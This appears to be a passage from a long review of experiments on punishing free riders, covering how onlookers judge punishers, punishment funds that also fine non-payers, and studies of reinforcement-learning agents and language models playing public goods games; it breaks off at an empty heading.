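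Jordan and colleagues explain this with a model in which trustworthy people are more likely than exploitative people to find punishing worthwhile. An example shows why a chance to help changes what people can infer from punishing. Suppose that Ben has 1,000 potential partners, 500 trustworthy and 500 exploitative, and that he gains 1 point from dealing with a trustworthy partner and loses 2 from dealing with an exploitative one. If 40% of the trustworthy partners and 10% of the exploitative ones punish, the punishers are 200 trustworthy people and 50 exploitative ones. Ben would gain 200 points and lose 100 by dealing with all of them, so on average he benefits from dealing with a punisher.

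Suppose that all 1,000 also had a chance to help someone, and that 80% of the trustworthy people and 10% of the exploitative ones did so, whether or not they punished. Among the punishers, 40 trustworthy people and 45 exploitative ones failed to help. If Ben dealt with all 85, he would gain 40 points from the trustworthy ones and lose 90 to the exploitative ones. Ann's fine is still evidence that she is trustworthy, but if she refused to help when she had the chance, Ben should avoid her.

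The experiment supports the prediction better than the reason behind it. Jordan and colleagues suggest that trustworthy people lose less by punishing because they have more partners to protect them from revenge, and because they gain more from preventing harm to others. But they did not vary how much people lose by punishing in the experiment. They relied on participants' existing inclinations to punish, help and repay trust.

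A second experiment tested whether choosers sent punishers more money out of fear. Some choosers played an ultimatum game instead of a trust game. In an ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum, and if the other rejects the proposal, both get nothing. A reputation for retaliating is valuable in this game because proposers have to offer more to someone who might reject a low offer. But choosers offered punishers only 3 percentage points more than non-punishers, while those who played the trust game sent punishers 16 points more. Fear may therefore explain a little of the extra money punishers received in the trust game, but not most of it.

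Other researchers have reached less favourable conclusions about punishing when helping is an alternative. Przepiorka and Liebe state their conclusion in the title of a 2016 paper, *Generosity is a sign of trustworthiness—the punishment of selfishness is not*. The title of a 2021 paper by Dhaliwal, Patil and Cushman, *Reputational and cooperative benefits of third-party compensation*, suggests that people who compensate victims benefit from doing so. Ann may therefore lose potential partners to a rival who helped Dev's victims instead of punishing Dev.

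### The role that the punisher would fill

Barclay measured trust in punishers by how much people would send them when the punishers were responders, as did Jordan and colleagues. Horita (2010) studied other roles in *Punishers May Be Chosen as Providers But Not as Recipients*. Fifty-seven students at Hokkaido University in Japan read about two people who had both cooperated, one of whom had then paid to punish a non-cooperator. For each of eight roles, the students said which of the two they would rather play with.

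| Role of the other person | Students who chose the punisher |
|---|---|
| Divides money between himself and the student | 77% |
| Partner in a prisoner's dilemma | 69% |
| Responder in a trust game | 66% |
| Proposer in an ultimatum game | 58% |
| Truster in a trust game | 36% |
| Receives whatever the student gives him | 33% |
| Member of the student's public goods group | 31% |
| Responder in an ultimatum game | 28% |

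The students preferred the punisher as a partner when the partner would decide how much money they got, though the 58% who chose him as an ultimatum proposer could be due to chance. They tended to avoid him when they would decide how much he got. Even in the trust game, they preferred him as a responder but not as a truster. The choices were hypothetical and the group was small, but the figure for responders agrees with the findings of Barclay and of Jordan and colleagues, whose participants played for money.

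Self-interest can explain most of these preferences. A person who pays to punish unfairness may reject a low offer in an ultimatum game, so students expected to earn less with him as the responder. The public goods game is an exception. Students expected to earn about 1,600 yen more, out of roughly 15,000, in a group with the punisher than in one with the non-punisher, but more than two-thirds chose the non-punisher's group. They may have worried that the punisher would punish them if they contributed too little. If so, people avoid punishers in the kind of group that needs someone to punish free riders.

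People are more willing to have a punisher watch somebody else. In one experiment in *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, 399 recipients in a dictator game could decide whether to have a punisher who could act against the allocator, and 67% wanted one. Recipients hoped that this would make the allocator share more. *Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners* (Batistoni, Barclay and Raihani, 2022) cites evidence that when people want a tough leader, they prefer a punisher to someone who compensates victims.

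Punishing Dev may therefore help Ann only if she can later hold a position where others depend on her fairness. It may count against her if she wants people to be generous to her or a group to admit her as an ordinary member.

### Punishing as a group member or as an outsider

Li and Mifune (2023), in *Punishment in the public goods game is evaluated negatively*, observe that in past studies people mostly judged punishers negatively in public goods games but judged third-party punishers positively. They tried to explain the difference by the offender's motive, since onlookers might approve of punishing only greedy people. Someone who keeps their money in a public goods game may be greedy, or may fear that the others will keep theirs. In the dictator game, which third-party experiments often use, a selfish allocator has nothing to fear and so must be greedy.

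Li and Mifune wrote scenarios that varied the free rider's apparent motive by changing when he decided. In some he decided first, without knowing what the others would do, and in some he decided last, after everyone else had cooperated. In the first study, 240 Japanese students rated a cooperator who had punished the free rider and cooperators who had not. They rated the punisher lower in every version, even when the free rider had decided last and could only have been greedy.

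In the second study, 602 people recruited online read about either a public goods game or a two-person prisoner's dilemma. In both, the person who could punish was an outsider. Participants still judged the punisher worse than the non-punisher in the public goods game and better in the prisoner's dilemma. They thought worse of free riders who had decided last, so they had noticed the difference in motive, but it did not change their view of the people who punished those free riders.

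Li and Mifune conclude that neither the offender's motive nor the punisher's involvement explains the difference between the games. Horita also found no significant difference between involved and uninvolved punishers. However, participants judged punishers in the public goods game much less harshly in the second study than in the first. The effect size (partial eta squared) for the gap between punisher and non-punisher fell from 0.37 to 0.03. Involvement may therefore matter, because the punisher was a victim of the free rider in the first study but an outsider in the second. Other differences between the studies could also explain the change. The participants came from different populations, and in the first study the punisher was the only one of three cooperators to punish, which may have made him look like a troublemaker.

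The ratings also measure more than trust. Li and Mifune averaged participants' answers about trustworthiness, likability and kindness, and separately asked whether they would give the person directions or help him with heavy luggage. The students in Barclay's study trusted punishers more but did not find them nicer, so punishers could get a lower average rating even if participants trusted them equally or more. The small positive effect in the prisoner's dilemma could likewise understate how much people trust outside punishers.

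Li and Mifune raise one remaining possibility, that people judge punishment differently in a group than between two individuals. Members of a group can often exclude a free rider or gossip about him, so onlookers may think a fine is unnecessary. But people cannot always dislike punishment in groups, since Barclay's students came to trust punishers after five rounds of a public goods game.

### How severe the punishment was

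Rockenbach and Milinski (2011), in *To qualify as a social partner, humans hide severe punishment*, let participants pay to hide their actions from observers who would choose partners. Participants hid low contributions and severe punishment, and showed high contributions. The observers chose high contributors, and whether someone had punished seemed to make no difference to their choice.

So people spent money to hide something that the observers apparently ignored. Perhaps they overestimated how much others would mind, or perhaps they wanted to avoid a reputation that could hurt them elsewhere, possibly with the people they punish. *Motivations to reciprocate cooperation and punish defection*, which compares people in the United States and Japan, reports that punishing partners drives them away. Even if onlookers don't mind that Ann fined Dev, he may refuse to deal with her again, and she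 then loses what she would have gained from working with him once he reformed.

Nelissen (2008), in *The price you pay*, found the opposite effect when he varied how much people had spent on punishing unfair behaviour. Participants preferred only the biggest spenders as partners, and in a trust game they sent more money only to those spenders.

The two results are easier to reconcile if people judge punishers by both their sacrifice and the damage they do. Spending a lot shows that Ann is willing to give something up over unfairness, but hurting Dev badly may make her look cruel or vindictive. In most experiments, a punisher who spends more also takes more from the target. An experimenter could separate the sacrifice from the damage by varying how much the target loses for each point the punisher spends. If onlookers value the sacrifice, they should trust a punisher more when she spends 4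 points to remove 4 than when she spends 1 point to remove 4.

### Whether people punish in order to be chosen

In an online experiment by Batistoni and colleagues, 902 third parties decided how much of 50 cents to spend if an allocator was unfair. About half could only punish the allocator, and the rest could only help his victim. Each cent spent on punishing took one cent from the allocator, so third parties could not get ahead of him by punishing. This gave punishers a good chance of appearing fair. The third parties then had a chance to be the responder in a trust game with a bystander.

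In one version, the bystander knew nothing about the third party's earlier decision. In another, the bystander knew the decision but could not choose a partner. In the last, the bystander saw the decisions of two third parties and chose between them. If people punish to attract partners, third parties should have spent the most on punishment in the last version.

Third parties spent about 5 cents more when a bystander would see their decision than when nobody would, and about 8 cents more when the bystander would also choose a partner. The 3-cent difference could easily be due to chance. When a bystander would choose, spending on punishment rose about 4 cents less than spending on help. So people cared about being seen, but there is no clear evidence that they competed to be chosen, either by punishing or by helping. Earlier experiments had found competition through helping. Batistoni and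 colleagues suggest that being chosen was less attractive in their experiment because a bystander could choose someone and then send them nothing.

Bystanders mildly preferred punishers and very strongly preferred helpers. When two third parties had spent different amounts on punishing, bystanders chose the one who had spent more in 36 of 56 cases (64%). For helping, they chose the bigger spender in 63 of 65 cases (97%). In Jordan and colleagues' experiment, choosers gave punishing less weight when they could also see whether someone had helped. The bystanders here could not make that comparison, so punishing seems to make someone less appealing as a partner than helping does, even when bystanders can see only the punishing.

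The averages give a rough estimate of how much third parties gained from this preference. Bystanders sent about 18 cents, which tripled to 54, and third parties returned about a third, so a chosen third party kept about 36 cents. Spending more than a rival on punishment raised the chance of being chosen from 36% to 64%, which was worth about 10 cents. The equivalent gain for helping was about 34 cents. Third parties in the punishment versions spent 9 cents on average, so spending more than a rival could pay for itself, but only narrowly.

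Punishing probably did not pay when third parties had no chance of being chosen as partners. Each extra cent they spent on punishment brought them about 0.3 cents more from the bystander, or 0.9 cents after tripling. If they returned a third of that, they recovered about 0.6 cents. These figures assume a single trust game, however. As Barclay notes, a good reputation is worth more to someone who can use it many times, and a punisher who meets new partners every week might recover her costs several times over.

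About half of the bystanders misunderstood some part of the instructions, and the link between spending and trust was stronger among the rest. Third parties who spent more also returned more, so bystanders were right to trust them.

Third parties who could have helped but gave nothing were less trustworthy than those who could have punished but spent nothing. Bystanders chose the third party who had helped less in only 2 of 65 cases, but chose the one who had punished less in 20 of 56. If Ben does not punish Dev, a potential partner learns little about how Ben will behave later and has little reason to avoid him. Ben therefore loses few partners by leaving the punishment to Ann, though she may gain some by punishing.

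## Punishment funds that also fine those who do not pay in

In the experiments described so far, someone decided case by case whether to fine or reward a particular person. A group can also set a rule in advance. Most states use taxes to pay for a police force and prosecute people who evade those taxes, so refusing to pay for enforcement is itself an offence. Researchers can test a simple version of this arrangement, called pool punishment, in the laboratory.

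### How a punishment fund works

In a game with pool punishment, players contribute to the common fund as before and can also pay a fee into a punishment fund. They decide whether to pay the fee before they learn what the others contributed. The punishment fund then fines everyone who did not contribute, and nobody picks the targets. If the rules include second-order punishment, the fund also fines players who did not pay the fee ("non-payers"), even if they contributed in full.

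One drawback of a punishment fund is that players owe the fee even when nobody offends, whereas peer punishers then pay nothing. The advantage is that the fee shows who supports enforcement. Suppose that Ann would punish any free rider and Ben never would. With peer punishment, if everyone contributes, Ann and Ben behave identically, and Cara cannot fine Ben for ignoring an offence. With a punishment fund, Ann pays her fee and Ben does not, so Cara can tell them apart even in a round without offences.

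Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues (2010), in *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons*, explain that when everyone contributes, peer punishers and non-punishers earn the same, so people who copy the most successful have no reason to copy one rather than the other. The number of non-punishers can then grow by chance until too few punishers remain to deter free riders. Sasaki, Uchida and colleagues (2014), in *Evolution of sanctioning systems and opting out of games of life*, find it ironic that peer punishment lasts better if a few free riders survive.

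A fund can also stop the regress of ever higher levels of punishment. Each payment funds both the fines on free riders and the fines on players who do not pay in, so a player cannot support one without the other. The fund's rule thus creates the link between the two that Axelrod had to build into his agents.

Sigmund and colleagues simulated a population in which people copied whoever earned more. They could contribute, free ride, punish as peers, pay into a fund, or stay out of the game for a small secure income. Without second-order punishment, peer punishers did best. In a limiting case solved exactly, they made up about 95% of a population of 100 on average over the long run. With second-order punishment, fund payers took over completely, although average earnings were lower. Both results required the option to stay out, and free riders won when everyone had to play. The option matters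 because staying out earns more than playing when free riders dominate, and once most people have left, a few contributors can start again.

The fine for not paying must also be larger than the fee. Perc (2012), in *Sustainable institutionalized punishment requires elimination of second-order free-riders*, simulated agents on a grid with a fee of 1 and a fine for non-payers that was half the fine for free riders. Non-payers displaced the payers when the fine for free riders was 1.99, but died out when it was 2.01, which put the fine for non-payers just above the fee. The fund could then cover its costs even with many free riders, in some cases up to half the population.

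### Adding the rule to peer and pool punishment

In *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment*, Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski (2012) tested these predictions with 100 volunteers in groups of five. In each round, a player could take a secure €0.40 or join a public goods game. Contributing cost €0.50, and the experimenters multiplied the contributions by 3.1 and divided them among the players in the game. If all five contributed and nobody punished, each earned €1.05.

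Peer punishers paid €0.50 for each person they punished and took €1 from that person. In the groups with a fund, players could pay a €0.50 tax for a "police", and each free rider lost €1 for every player who had paid. Some groups could use both methods. After two practice games, all groups played 25 rounds. In the last 15 rounds, players who contributed but did not punish faced the same fines as free riders. The table shows what changed significantly when this rule began.

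| Punishment available | Groups | Contributing | Free riding | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer only | 6 | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Fund only | 6 | Rose | Fell | Fell by about a third |
| Peer and fund | 8 | No clear change | Fell | Fell |

With peer punishment alone, the new rule rarely applied, because most players contributed and there were few free riders whom others could fail to punish.

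With a fund, the rule applied in every round. If four players pay the tax and Ben does not, he saves €0.50 but loses €4. Even if only one other player pays, Ben loses €1, so paying is still cheaper. In the groups with only a fund, a majority paid the tax in an average of 83% of the last ten rounds. In the groups that could use both a fund and peer punishment, the figure was 87.5%, and peer punishment almost disappeared. Only the 87.5% figure was significantly above half, because six groups were too few to establish this for the 83% figure.

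Before the rule began, players who had both methods available made little use of either. They used the fund slightly more than peer punishment, contrary to the model's prediction.

All groups played with the rule only in the later rounds, so experience might explain part of the change, but probably not most of it, because the groups with only peer punishment followed the same schedule and did not change significantly. It is hard to tell from this experiment whether people prefer pool punishment, as the paper's title claims. Once others were paying the tax, a player could avoid a fine only by paying too or giving up the game for €0.40. A better test of preference would let players choose between groups with different rules.

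### Letting players choose their rules

In *The evolution of sanctioning institutions*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2015) ran such a test with 238 first-year students in Vienna. The students played 50 rounds in 18 groups of 12 to 14. At the start of each round, every player received 3 units and chose between a game without punishment, a game with peer punishment, a game with a punishment fund, and staying out for an extra 0.5 units. They then played only with group members who had chosen the same game.

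In each game, players could contribute 1 unit, which the experimenters tripled and divided among the *other* players. When everyone contributed, each player gained 2 units, or 1.5 if everyone also paid the fund's fee of 0.5. The fund fined only non-contributors in half of the groups, and also fined players who did not pay its fee in the other half. Peer punishers could fine only non-contributors in both halves.

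| | Fund fined only non-contributors | Fund also fined non-payers |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the fund game in round 1 | 31% | 36% |
| Chose the fund game in round 50 | 19% | 63% |
| Chose the peer game in round 1 | 56% | 55% |
| Chose the peer game in round 50 | 48% | 33% |
| Groups that settled on the fund game | 0 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Groups that settled on the peer game | 3 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| Contributed, over all rounds and games | 49% | 88% |

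Students began with similar preferences in both halves and changed them as they saw how the games worked. Members of the fund that did not fine non-payers paid the fee in only 54 of 1,149 decisions, so free riders rarely faced any deterrent. Members paid in 3,155 of 3,174 decisions when the fund did fine non-payers.

The peer game had the usual second-order free-rider problem. In the groups where the fund fined non-payers, players who punished as peers ended a round with 3.78 units on average, while contributors who left the punishing to others ended with 4.77. Fund payers ended with 4.49, close to the maximum possible when everyone paid. Players therefore earned more by paying into the fund than by punishing as peers, but they earned still more by joining the peer game and leaving the punishing to others. Only 9% of decisions in that peer game were to punish, though this was enough to keep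 free riding at 16%.

Many students may have chosen strategies for their earnings, so their choices do not necessarily mean that they approved of fining non-payers. They had 15 seconds to decide, and the screen showed what each strategy had earned. When they switched strategies, they chose one with currently higher earnings 71% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues also left out revenge, the punishment of cooperators, and corruption. Peer punishment might have been less popular if free riders could have retaliated, as they did in Rennes, and the fund might have been less popular if someone could have stolen from it.

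### Whom the fund should fine first

The funds in these two experiments could never run out of money. A single €0.50 tax payment let the "police" take €1 from each of the other four players. Real enforcers have limited budgets, so they may have to decide whether to pursue people who break the main rule or people who do not pay for enforcement.

*Punishing second-order free riders before first-order free riders* (Ozono, Kamijo and Shimizu, 2017) reports two experiments on this choice with 288 students. Groups of four played for 15 periods with the same 20 tokens and returns as Ann, Ben, Cara and Dev. Each player also received 9 tokens per period and could pay any number of them into a punishment fund. In the first experiment, each token in the fund removed one token from an offender. The fund took everything from the worst offender, then from the next, until its money ran out. A player who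 contributed all 20 tokens could not be fined for low contributions, and one who paid all 9 into the fund could not be fined for low payments.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara contribute everything and Dev contributes nothing, but Dev pays his 9 tokens into the punishment fund and Ben does not. The fund then has 27 tokens. The table shows what each player ends up with, depending on whom the fund fines first.

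| | Ann | Ben | Cara | Dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any fines | 24 | 33 | 24 | 44 |
| Non-contributors first | 24 | 33 | 24 | 17 |
| Non-payers first | 24 | 6 | 24 | 44 |
| Non-payers first, once Ben pays too | 24 | 24 | 24 | 8 |

Fining non-contributors first uses up the money on Dev and leaves Ben 9 tokens ahead of Ann, even though it seems fairer. If Ann and Cara stop paying in, as Ben did, the fund will soon be too small to deter Dev. Fining non-payers first means that Ben is fined despite contributing everything, while Dev escapes a fine despite contributing nothing. But Ben would have kept 24 tokens by paying, so he has good reason to pay next time. The fund then has 36 tokens, and Dev is the only one left to fine. He ends with 8 tokens, when he could have had 32 by contributing.

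Fines for non-payment also change the decision from a public goods problem into a coordination game, in which people do best by doing what the others do. In a simpler fund that fines only non-payers, suppose each of four players has one token to pay or keep. If the other three pay and Ben keeps his token, he is fined 3 tokens. If two of the others pay, their 2 tokens are spread over two non-payers, so Ben's fine equals the token he kept. If only one or none of the others pays, he does better by keeping it. Both everyone paying and nobody paying can therefore be stable. Ozono and colleagues expected most groups to end up paying, because people in coordination games tend to choose the safe option and the fund never fines a payer.

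In the second experiment, each token paid into the fund took three tokens from offenders. The results below are for periods 8 to 14. "High" means significantly higher than every "low" in the same column.

| Whom the fund fined | Payments, 1 to 1 | Contributions, 1 to 1 | Payments, 1 to 3 | Contributions, 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only non-contributors | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Non-contributors, then non-payers | Low | Low | High | High |
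| Non-payers, then non-contributors | High | High | High | High |
| Only non-payers | High | Low | – | – |

When punishment was weak, the fund that fined non-payers first was the only one with high contributions. Each of the 13 groups with this fund paid more into it than any of the 10 groups whose fund fined only non-contributors. When punishment was strong, the order of fining no longer mattered. In the example above, the 27 tokens would be worth 81, enough to take everything from both Ben and Dev in either order. In the groups whose fund fined non-contributors first, every player contributed everything from the fourth period on.

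Even when punishment was strong, groups whose fund fined only non-contributors had lower payments and contributions than groups whose fund also fined non-payers. Non-payers in the first kind of group could keep their tokens without being fined, so each player again preferred to leave the funding to someone else.

A fund that fined only non-payers collected a lot of money but did little for cooperation. Ozono and colleagues point out that this would suit a ruler who kept whatever the fund did not spend. When punishment was weak, the two funds that dealt with non-payers first had the largest surpluses, with no significant difference between them. A self-interested ruler would therefore have little reason to punish non-contributors, like the leaders in the earlier experiment who punished only followers who gave them no support.

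### Why people pay into a fund but let non-punishers off

Players in the repeated group games seldom fined people for failing to punish, yet almost everyone paid into a fund that fined non-payers. These findings are compatible because paying a fee is different from choosing to fine somebody. Cara gives up money she could safely have kept when she fines Ben for sparing Dev, whereas paying her fee protects her from a larger loss. She need not care whether Ben pays or think that he should. In Traulsen and colleagues' experiment and in the one on the order of fines, the experimenters also set the rule, so players never had to decide whether non-payers deserved a fine.

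It is more surprising that people would choose such a rule themselves. Hilbe, Traulsen and colleagues (2014), in *Democratic decisions establish stable authorities that overcome the paradox of second-order punishment*, studied this choice with 125 students at the University of Kiel in groups of five. The students first tried two funds, one that fined only non-contributors and one that also fined those who did not pay into the fund. With the second fund, the share who contributed rose from 61% to 97%, and average earnings from €0.63 to €0.86 per round.

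The students then played 15 more rounds. Fifteen groups held one secret vote on which fund to use throughout, and 12 of them voted to fine non-payers. In the other ten groups, each student chose a fund every round and played only with those who had made the same choice. Eight of these groups began with a majority against fining non-payers, although all ten had earned more with those fines.

In a questionnaire, students who could choose every round suggested that they had hoped everyone would play fair without a punishment institution. But only one of the 25 groups managed this in all 15 rounds: it chose the fund without fines for non-payers, and then everyone cooperated without anyone paying into the fund.

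These students' initial reluctance fits the finding that people rarely choose to carry out second-order punishment. With experience, their support for fining non-payers rose from 20% in the first five rounds to 55% in the last five, similar to the rise among Zhang and colleagues' students. They still earned less over the 15 rounds than the students who had voted, €0.64 compared with €0.86.

Hilbe and colleagues suggest two reasons why voting helped. The vote settled the rule for 15 rounds, so students may have thought further ahead. It also bound everyone, so a student could support the stricter fund without taking on an obligation that others could avoid. The experiment changed both features at once, so it cannot separate their effects.

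### What the funds cost

When the fund fined non-payers, players earned less in Traulsen and colleagues' experiment but more in Hilbe and colleagues'. Much of the difference comes from the size of the fee. The next table shows what each player would gain if everyone contributed, and how much of that gain would remain if everyone also paid the full fee.

| Experiment | Gain from full cooperation | Fee | What remains |
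|---|---|---|---|
| Traulsen and colleagues | €1.05 | €0.50 | €0.55 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2 units | 0.5 units | 1.5 units |
| Ozono and colleagues | 12 tokens | 9 tokens | 3 tokens |
| Hilbe and colleagues | €1.05 | €0.15 | €0.90 |

In Traulsen and colleagues' experiment, most of the money spent on the fund added no deterrence. A player in a full group who withheld €0.50 lost €0.31 in returns, so he gained €0.19 by free riding. One player paying into the fund was enough to make this unprofitable, because it led to a €1 fine. But the rule of fining those who did not pay in pushed all five players to pay, at a total cost of €2.50 per round. Hilbe and colleagues let the players who paid in share a mostly fixed cost, so five of them paid only €0.75 in total.

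Traulsen and colleagues chose the high cost to follow the model and to see whether players would end up with the stable arrangement even if another paid better. Their result therefore does not mean that a fund must make a group poorer.

The benefit also depends on how much people would cooperate without the rule. Most of Traulsen and colleagues' players already contributed, so the rule could not raise contributions much. In Ozono and colleagues' experiments, the fund that fined non-payers first raised contributions when punishment was weak, but group earnings were not significantly higher than with the other funds. Players kept paying into it after everyone contributed, and the fee took up to three-quarters of what they gained from cooperating.

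A fund could return some of this money when there is nobody to fine. Zhang and colleagues mention partial refunds as a possible improvement, but they left them out to avoid making it too easy for the fund to succeed. Members would still reveal their support by paying in advance, and full cooperation would cost them less. But whoever manages the fund might prefer to keep the money.

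## Experiments with artificial agents that can punish and reward

People come to these experiments with opinions about fairness and long experience of dealing with others, but artificial agents may have neither. An agent trained by reinforcement learning starts by acting at random and gradually repeats whatever earns it more points, so it learns about punishment only from the game. A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, has learned from a vast amount of human writing before an experimenter describes the game and asks for a move. That writing probably includes reports of well-known human experiments.

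### Agents that learn by trial and error

Dasgupta and Musolesi trained groups of five agents on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. After each round, agents could punish their own partner (direct punishment), a player in somebody else's game (third-party punishment), or either, depending on the version. The researchers ran each version 20 times, and each run trained the agents for 2,000 episodes of ten rounds.

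Every agent had a public reputation score. Cooperating raised it by 1 and defecting lowered it by 1, while punishing a defector raised it by 2 and punishing a cooperator lowered it by 3. In half of the versions, agents used these scores to choose a partner at the start of each episode, so an agent that punished defectors could play more games.

An agent that punished another lost 10 points, and its target lost 3. If the target was a defector, the punisher got 7 points back, for a net loss of 3. With these payoffs, the agents did not learn to punish in any version, and cooperation did not emerge. When Dasgupta and Musolesi raised the refund to 12 points, so that punishing a defector gained the punisher 2 points overall, cooperation emerged in every version.

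One likely reason is that a punisher lost its 3 points at once, but agents chose partners only once every ten rounds. To learn that punishing was worthwhile, an agent would have had to connect an extra game with a punishment many moves earlier, whereas a person can work out the connection in advance.

The profit from punishing did not do the damage that bonuses for punishers did in the dictator games described earlier. Here punishers received the bonus only if their target had defected, and the program identified defectors without error, which real groups can seldom do.

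Once punishing was profitable, agents chose cooperators as partners almost every time. They did not prefer punishers in general, but with direct punishment they learned to prefer agents that had mostly punished defectors. The reputation score gave those agents extra points, so the experimenters had built in part of this preference.

Agents could not punish non-punishers. An agent deciding whether to punish saw only the last moves of the two players it was judging, and the reputation score combined all of an agent's past behaviour in a single number.

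Third-party punishment led to more cooperation than direct punishment, and combining the two led to the most. But agents earned the most in total with direct punishment, because they ended up punishing least. With third-party punishment, agents never entirely stopped punishing cooperators.

Dasgupta and Musolesi took the idea of paying punishers from an earlier experiment by Köster and colleagues, in which 12 agents gathered berries and could punish each other for breaking rules. Adding pointless rules reduced the punishment of agents that had done nothing wrong, apparently because the extra rules made it easier to learn what punishment was for.

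More recently, *Avalon-M1* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a language model on rewards for the whole group and tested it in a public goods game as training progressed. Without punishment, average contributions reached 81% of the endowment at training step 100, fell to 31% by step 150 and then partly recovered. With a punishment stage, average contributions stayed between 94% and 97% throughout.

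The gap is large, but it is little evidence of which agents would give up some of their own payoff to enforce contributions. When nearly everyone contributes nearly everything, agents have almost nobody to punish, and second-order free riding does the group no harm. Contributions in the version with punishment also showed no trend during training. The model may therefore have already learned from human writing that free riders are likely to be punished, before the group rewards had any effect.

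### A metanorm written into the instructions

*Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues, 2025) tested Boyd and Richerson's strategies with language models. Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct played eight characters in two groups of four. The characters met in a café or a pub and split the bill equally. Each could order a budget meal or defect by ordering a more expensive one, which the others would help pay for.

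The instructions gave each character one of four strategies. "Moralists" ordered the budget meal and punished defectors and, at every level, non-punishers. "Cooperator-punishers" punished only defectors, and "easy-going cooperators" punished nobody. "Reluctant cooperators" defected until someone punished them and cooperated from then on.

There were six simulations of ten meals each, with two starting mixes and three settings for the cost of punishment. Both mixes included two cooperator-punishers and one easy-going cooperator.

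| Loss to the target for each point spent | Start: 3 moralists, 2 reluctant cooperators | Start: 2 moralists, 3 reluctant cooperators |
|---|---|---|
| Left to the language model | Reluctant cooperators took over | Reluctant cooperators dominated |
| 3 points | Moralists and cooperator-punishers remained | Everyone became a moralist |
| 6 points | Everyone became a moralist | Moralists and cooperator-punishers remained |

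The characters could see who had failed to punish, and moralists punished those who had. But the characters were following instructions, so we can't tell from the experiment whether a language model would choose to punish non-punishers. The researchers report that the model applied the strategies correctly after they spent considerable time adjusting the prompts, since long, complex prompts had produced inconsistent answers.

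A formula, not the model, determined which strategies spread. After each meal, it compared each character with another chosen at random. If the other had earned *d* points more, the character switched to the other's strategy with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)). A lead of 3 points gives a 95% chance of switching, and equal earnings give a 50% chance.

Once nobody defects or stands by, moralists and cooperator-punishers earn the same, so characters switch between the two strategies at random. In a population of eight, one strategy can easily disappear by chance. This may be why moralists took over at 6 points from one starting mix and at 3 points from the other. Warnakulasuriya and colleagues ran each combination only once and acknowledge that their results need more systematic testing. They also ran no simulation without moralists, so it is unclear whether punishing non-punishers helped at all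 or whether cooperator-punishers would have been enough.

In *Internal vs. External* (2026), language-model agents discussed what rules their group should have. In 30 runs across three environments, they never proposed that members should pay to punish each other. Every penalty they proposed was one that the simulation or an overseer would administer. An evolutionary search for good rules did produce peer punishment. The agents' proposals resemble a punishment fund in that they leave the fines to an institution.

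### One token to reward or punish

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) let language models choose between rewards and punishments. They adapted a 2006 experiment with human players by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach. Seven copies of the same model played for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent joined either a group with sanctions or a group without them, then decided how many of 20 tokens to contribute. The program multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and divided them equally among its members.

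Agents in the group with sanctions could then spend up to 20 further tokens to reward or punish each other, and keep any they did not spend. Each token spent either added 1 token to another agent's earnings or removed 3. Each agent earned 52 tokens per round if everyone contributed everything and nobody punished, and 40 if everyone contributed nothing.

At these rates, punishment took fewer tokens than reward. With all seven agents in one group, an agent that contributes 20 tokens gets about 4.6 of them back, so it loses 15.4. The other six could cancel the advantage of free riding by spending about 5.1 tokens in total on fines. To do the same with rewards, they would have to give a contributor 15.4 tokens more than a free rider.

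The models nevertheless rewarded more than they punished. In the table's fourth column, 0.5 means one punishment for every two rewards. The last column is calculated from the other figures. Rewards only move tokens between agents, so without punishment average earnings would equal 40 plus 0.6 times the average contribution, and any shortfall must come from punishment.

| Players | Contribution (of 20) | Joined the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward | Earnings per round | Lost to punishment |
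|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (2006) | 18.3 | 93% in the final rounds | 1.66 | – | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0.06 | 46.8 | 4.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 | 41.4 | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 | 45.7 | 2.9 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 | 48.1 | 0.2 |
| o3-mini, high | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 | 37.0 | 10.6 |
| o3-mini, medium | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 41.5 | 5.2 |
| o3-mini, low | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 | 43.7 | 1.9 |
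| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 | 43.5 | 2.1 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 39.8 | 3.4 |

The last five rows show reasoning models, which OpenAI trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The o3-mini labels give the amount of reasoning. Each row averages five runs, except those for o1-preview and o3-mini at its high setting, which had one run each because of their cost.

Llama contributed the most, but GPT-4o earned the most because it hardly punished anyone. At its high setting, o3-mini contributed almost as much as GPT-4o but earned less than the 40 tokens it would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. Players in Rennes did equally badly when they could take revenge in a second round.

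Rewards were probably not the reason Llama's contributions stayed high. If agents all reward each other equally, they end up where they began. In a further run, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues reduced the damage from a punishment token from 3 tokens to 1, and Llama still contributed 18.8 of its 20 tokens. Its tendency to contribute was so strong that it may have needed neither rewards nor punishments. None of the four models without special training in reasoning ever contributed 5 tokens or fewer, so their agents met no serious free riders.

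The experiment also could not show whether agents would punish non-punishers or reward punishers. The data from earlier rounds included how much each agent had punished and rewarded, but the program gave the agents new labels every round. An agent that noticed a non-punisher or a punisher therefore could not find it again to punish or reward it, except perhaps by guessing from its contributions.

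The shuffled labels also protected punishers from personal revenge. Even so, in the groups where cooperation grew, 31% of agents' explanations for their sanctions mentioned avoiding retaliation or punishment. These agents may have misunderstood the game or produced the kind of explanation that people often give for sparing an offender. GPT-4o sorted the explanations into categories, which adds some uncertainty to the figure.

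### Punishment that lowers contributions

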